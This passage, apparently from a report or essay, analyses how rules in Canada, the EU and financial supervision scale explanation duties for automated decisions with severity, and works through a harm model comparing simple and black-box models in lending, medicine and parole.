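| II (26–50%) | Moderate, short-term, likely reversible | The published account, plus individual reasons for every refusal or regulatory action | The system may decide | Assistant deputy minister |
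| III (51–75%) | High, possibly ongoing, difficult to reverse | As for Level II | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (76–100%) | Very high, perpetual, irreversible | As for Level II | A person | Treasury Board |

Judging by *Directive*, a legal reference article (Mabkhout, 2026), the text in force matches the draft on several of these points. The text ranks the levels by how serious and reversible the effects are, requires a person to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV, and requires a detailed explanation of how and why a decision was made.

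Under the draft, the published account covers the system's role, its input data and their sources, the criteria it applies, the results of any audits, and the main factors behind its decisions. Anyone the department refuses also gets a plain-language explanation of the decision in their case. This includes the main factors that led to the system's output, such as the scoring or the weights of certain factors, and how officers used that output.

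The explanation owed to the person affected therefore increases only once, between Levels I and II. Someone refused a modest grant at Level II gets the same kind of reasons as someone whose life is permanently changed by a Level IV decision. Other safeguards keep increasing with severity. Level IV requires two expert reviewers instead of one, recurring staff training, and approval by a committee of ministers. Canada thus treats individual reasons as a minimum for any consequential decision and uses severity to determine how many other safeguards to add.

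This is a sensible reading of the severity principle, but it is hard to satisfy with a black-box model. The draft makes no exception for outputs that nobody can explain, so a department that can't state the principal factors would have to ask a review board for one and justify it in writing, under the general procedure in the scope guide.

### What the Canadian score measures

Severity accounts for less of the score than the names of the levels suggest. A system that gets the maximum for impact and type of decision, and nothing in the other areas, has 60 of 169 points, or 36%, which puts it at Level II. Level IV requires 129 points, so at least 69 must come from the project, the system, the algorithm and the data. A real system with grave effects will usually score points in those areas too, since it probably uses sensitive data about vulnerable people. Still, a simple program that makes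 irreversible decisions from a few clean facts could be placed at a lower level than its consequences warrant.

The deduction can also remove the requirement to give people reasons. A raw score of 48 is 28% of the maximum, which is Level II. With enough points for reducing risk, the score falls to 41, or 24%, which is Level I, where the department no longer has to give individual reasons for a refusal. In this narrow band, audit trails and consultations replace an explanation, although a wrong refusal does as much harm as before. The same deduction can move a system from Level III to Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

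A worse rule for black boxes is that departments should select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because an unknown safeguard earns no points, but for questions about risk it treats ignorance as safety. A department that bought its model from a secretive vendor and can't tell how it treats protected characteristics could get a lower risk score than one that investigated and found a problem. For risk questions, departments that don't know the answer should select the highest-scoring option instead.

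Mabkhout doubts that the directive has had much effect so far. Departments had published only 32 assessments, while a federal register listed more than 400 AI systems in use, in development or under consideration, though many of those would not need an assessment. The directive requires departments to tell people about existing ways to appeal but creates no concrete remedy of its own. It also doesn't address officers' tendency to defer to the system, and requiring a person to make the final decision does little to prevent this.

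### Classes by use, and by what matters to the bank

The AI Act sorts systems by their use, without a score, into classes from unacceptable to minimal risk, and the duties depend on the class. A credit model for individuals is high-risk whether the loan is €500 or €500,000, and the Act does not require a fuller explanation for the larger loan. This is crude, but it avoids arguments over scores. A bank can't move its credit model to a lower class by keeping good records.

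When a system is classified by its use, the classification has to change if the use changes. The Government of the Netherlands' *AI Impact assessment 2.0* (2023) calls for a new assessment whenever an organisation applies a system, or part of one, to a different purpose, such as using a model that recognises ships to recognise other vehicles. The consequences of a mistake differ between the two uses, even if the model's parameters are identical.

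Which systems count as high-risk is also open to dispute. Makers of some listed systems can argue that theirs poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They cannot argue this if the system profiles people. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed makers, users and experts for *Assessing high risk AI* (2025) and warned that, without further guidance, the classification could lead to loopholes.

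Anyone applying the severity principle has to decide first whose losses count. SR 26-2, the US guidance on model risk, calls for more rigour where a model matters more to the bank, which can rank models in the opposite order to the one an applicant would choose. A model that prices $2 billion of loans to large companies will rank far above one that decides on 300 small personal loans a year. Yet a wrong price costs a large company very little, while a person wrongly refused a loan may lose her job.

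### Waiving explanations for a better model

Only a few national financial authorities have issued specific guidelines on managing model risk. These guidelines require banks to rate the risk of each model and control the riskier ones more strictly. The rating usually reflects how much the bank relies on the model, the possible effect on customers, uncertainty about the inputs, and the model's complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that a black box in an important use will get a high rating, partly because it is a black box, so the rules require the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

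In the loan example, the scorecard and the black box decide on the same applications, so a wrong refusal is equally severe with either. Yet the rating gives extra points for complexity only to the black box. It makes sense to check a complex model more thoroughly, because people are less likely to spot its mistakes by reading it. But the extra points should lead to more testing rather than a demand for an explanation that the bank can't supply.

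Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would accept less explainability in return for better performance and adequate safeguards, which amounts to a limited waiver of the explainability requirement. One of their reasons is that a rule can exclude good estimates. Dutch authorities have noted that banks' estimates for capital purposes must be "plausible and intuitive", but that an AI model's counterintuitive result can be more accurate than a traditional model's.

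A waiver of this kind is only as good as its conditions. For a lender, they should include at least these:

- The model has to beat a well-built simpler one by a margin that the bank fixed beforehand, and has to do so again at every retest.
- The bank monitors results continuously, including results for separate groups.
- A person with enough time and authority can overrule the model.
- A *circuit breaker* switches the model off automatically when something looks wrong. If refusals jump from 20% to 30% in a week, for instance, the scorecard takes over until somebody has found out why.

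Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention two further limits for models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Supervisors could restrict complex models to certain kinds of risk, or apply an *output floor*. Suppose the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the bank's own model calculates €60 million. With a floor of 72.5%, as in the international Basel III rules, the bank must hold at least €72.5 million. The floor makes a mistake in the model less severe, so the bank needs less explanation of how the model works.

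Lenders could use the same approach elsewhere, for example by using a black box to decide only on loans below €2,000. But a capital floor protects depositors and the financial system and does nothing for a refused applicant. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that the guidelines they reviewed don't explicitly cover what a bank owes the customers its models affect. A waiver from a banking supervisor would therefore not change the applicant's rights under data-protection and credit law.

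Human oversight is the least certain of these conditions when a disaster can happen fast. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* summarises a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, which cites an automatic flight-control system on Boeing airliners. Pilots had too little knowledge of the system and too little training, so they hesitated or struggled to override it in emergencies, which contributed to fatal crashes. The system was not a machine-learning model, and its makers could have explained it. The pilots needed that explanation before they flew, because they had no time for one during an emergency.

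### What insurance supervisors suggest

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors published a fuller set of measures in 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. Supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their systems meaningfully, above all where a system materially affects consumers or the insurer's solvency, or where the insurer uses it to meet a legal requirement. Beyond that, the guidance gives several options:

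| Situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| The insurer wants to avoid the problem | Use only simple systems, or use complex ones only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models |
| It wants to use a complex system | Add tools such as SHAP or LIME, while recognising their limits |
| The risks are high, or those tools fall short | Consider a simpler model |
| The system may be unreliable in new or unexpected conditions | Make sure it fails safely or passes the case to a person |
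| Nobody can reach the desired level of explainability | Adopt and document other measures, such as stricter data management and human oversight |

The third and last rows can apply to the same system. If an insurer's model is high-risk and nobody can explain it, the guidance supports both replacing it with a simpler model and keeping it with extra safeguards. An insurer that has already paid for the model will prefer to keep it. The guidance would be stronger if it required the insurer to test the simpler model before relying on safeguards.

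The supervisors also single out decisions on claims and disputes about claims as areas where transparency and explainability are especially important. This is because refusing a claim can have more severe consequences than turning away a new customer. A rejected applicant can try another insurer the same day, but someone whose house has burned down can't take out a policy elsewhere to cover the fire.

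### When high stakes favour accuracy

Some people think severe consequences weaken the case for requiring an explanation. In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked on Twitter whether a cancer patient would want the law to forbid an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works, if a human surgeon cures 80%. An explanation doesn't cure patients, and the extra ten percentage points matter more the worse the disease is.

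The example is persuasive partly because it assumes that the cure rates are known, the patient chooses the surgeon, and she bears the consequences herself. A prisoner seeking parole doesn't choose the model, and the board can't easily learn how accurate it is. But the argument still applies outside surgery, because if a wrong output does terrible harm, an organisation needs a very good reason to prefer the model that makes more errors.

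In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, a simple model makes 600 errors and a black box makes 400. Appeals correct half of the simple model's errors, because the people affected can see what to dispute, but only a tenth of the black box's. That leaves 300 errors under the simple model and 360 under the black box, so the simple model does less lasting harm even though it is less accurate.

If nobody can undo the harm, the appeals come too late, and the totals are 600 and 400. Now the black box is better by a third. Most cases fall somewhere in between, since a successful appeal may restore the loan but not the months the applicant spent without a car. If *e* is the number of errors, *c* the share that appeals correct, *r* the share of the harm that a correction undoes, and *s* the harm from one uncorrected error, then

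total harm = s × e × (1 − c × r)

| Share of harm that a correction undoes | Simple model | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 360 |
| 80% | 360 | 368 |
| 50% | 450 | 380 |
| 0% | 600 | 400 |

The figures are in units of *s*. The two models tie when a correction undoes about 77% of the harm.

If every error were ten times as bad, both totals would be ten times as large and the same model would still be better. The size of the harm determines how much the choice matters, but not which model to choose. Reversibility does affect the choice. In this example, accuracy matters more when errors are harder to undo, which weakens the case for explanation. A rule that demands more explanation as severity rises would choose the worse model in the bottom two rows.

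The result also depends on how well the appeals work. If reviewers could rerun the black box with changed facts and correct a quarter of its errors instead of a tenth, 300 of its errors would stand. The simple model would then only tie with the black box where corrections undo all the harm, and would do worse everywhere else. The simple model's advantage also disappears if few people appeal. If only one in five of the people it wrongs appeals, at most 120 of its 600 errors get corrected, and the remaining 480 are more than the black box makes in total. A bank that defends a less accurate model by saying that people can contest its decisions should have to show that they do so.

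Doctors can also correct a model's errors before they treat anyone. Suppose they read the simple model's reasons and catch half of its 600 errors, as a doctor might catch the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. If they catch a tenth of the black box's 400 errors, 300 errors reach patients with the simple model and 360 with the black box, so the simple model is better even though the harm is irreversible. In practice, doctors don't reliably catch errors, as the experiment with biased X-ray models showed. A hospital should measure how many errors its staff catch with each model before it chooses the less accurate one.

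### Robbins: explain the decision, not the model

The philosopher Scott Robbins rejects the idea of demanding explicability from AI as such. His argument in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) has three parts:

1. The need for an explanation comes from a decision, its context and the harm it may do. It doesn't come from the kind of thing that made the decision.
2. People use AI for many low-risk purposes where nobody needs an explanation. A principle that covers all AI would give up those benefits for nothing.
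3. An explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision. But anyone who knows that could program those considerations directly, and would not need machine learning.

The last point is the catch in his title. If he is right, anyone who can use an explanation well doesn't need the model.

Robbins is right that the decision creates the need for an explanation. A loan applicant has the same claim to a reason whether a loan officer, a scorecard or a neural network turned her down, and US credit law treats her the same in each case. The 2019 guidelines partly meet this objection by making the need for explicability depend on the consequences of an error. Canada's levels also partly meet it, since they depend partly on the decision and cover simple rule-based programs as well as AI.

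His distinction also identifies uses where a hospital can accept a black box and still give the patient enough reasons. If a network flags a suspicious area on a scan and a biopsy then finds cancer, the surgeon can justify the operation by the biopsy, and nobody has to explain why the network flagged the scan. The Wisconsin court similarly required judges to have reasons for a sentence apart from the COMPAS score, but a judge has no test like a biopsy to settle the matter. The bank has no such test either. It based its refusal on the 9% estimate, so it can't explain the refusal without explaining the estimate. The same problem arises when the network wrongly passes a scan as clear, because no biopsy follows.

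The catch is less convincing, because knowing which considerations are acceptable is different from knowing how much weight each deserves. The bank knows that late payments are a fair ground for refusal and nationality is not, but it needs data to learn how much a second late payment raises the risk. A rule list or an additive model can learn this from past loans, and the applicant can still read the result. Machine learning is useful there even though everyone agreed beforehand on what should count. Robbins's objection is stronger against a network that has learned a pattern nobody has a name for. Even with a perfect description of that pattern, the bank couldn't say whether it is an acceptable ground for refusing a loan.

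### Fundamental rights and uses to refuse

The 2019 guidelines accept substitutes for an explanation only if the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. This condition applies however minor the consequences are. If a lender charges women one euro more because they are women, the discrimination is unlawful even though the loss is trivial. Making fewer errors overall is also no defence if 200 of the black box's 400 errors in the example fall on people of one nationality because of their nationality.

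EU law may allow a bank to apply a neutral requirement that disadvantages recent immigrants if the requirement serves a legitimate aim and is a proportionate way to achieve it. But the bank has to say what the requirement is before it can defend it. If it uses a black box, it may know that one group does worse but be unable to name the rule responsible. It then can't make a defence that a bank using a scorecard could.

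Only people who can recognise a breach can apply the proviso, and they are scarce. FRA found in interviews that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI outright, whatever the safeguards, including predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality traits. An explanation would not make that lawful. Other rules depend on how well a firm understands its model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks that a vendor's model is not fit for purpose if they don't fully understand it. Japan's regulator is more lenient and acknowledges that a bank may have to test such a model with the best information available. The stricter rule would affect many firms, since half of the British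 financial firms in a 2024 survey said that they only partly understood the AI they used because it came from a third party.

A ban on every model that a bank doesn't fully understand goes too far, since it would rule out a payslip reader whose results anyone can check. An organisation should refuse a black box in narrower circumstances:

- *A readable model does about as well.* The black box then adds no accuracy to set against the missing reasons, however mild the consequences of an error.
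- *The law requires a true and specific reason, and the organisation can't verify one.* Good test results don't satisfy a duty to tell an applicant why the bank refused her.
- *The harm is grave and nobody can measure the errors.* The bank can lend to a random sample of people it would otherwise refuse and see who repays. A parole board can hardly release a random sample of prisoners whom the model rates as dangerous, so it may never learn how many of them it kept in prison for nothing.

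Parole meets the last condition and probably the first, since a short rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on Florida data. Unlike the loan applicant, who can try another bank, the prisoner can't take her case to another board. A board that relied on a black box to deny her parole would be keeping her in prison without giving her a reason and without good evidence that the model is accurate for people like her.
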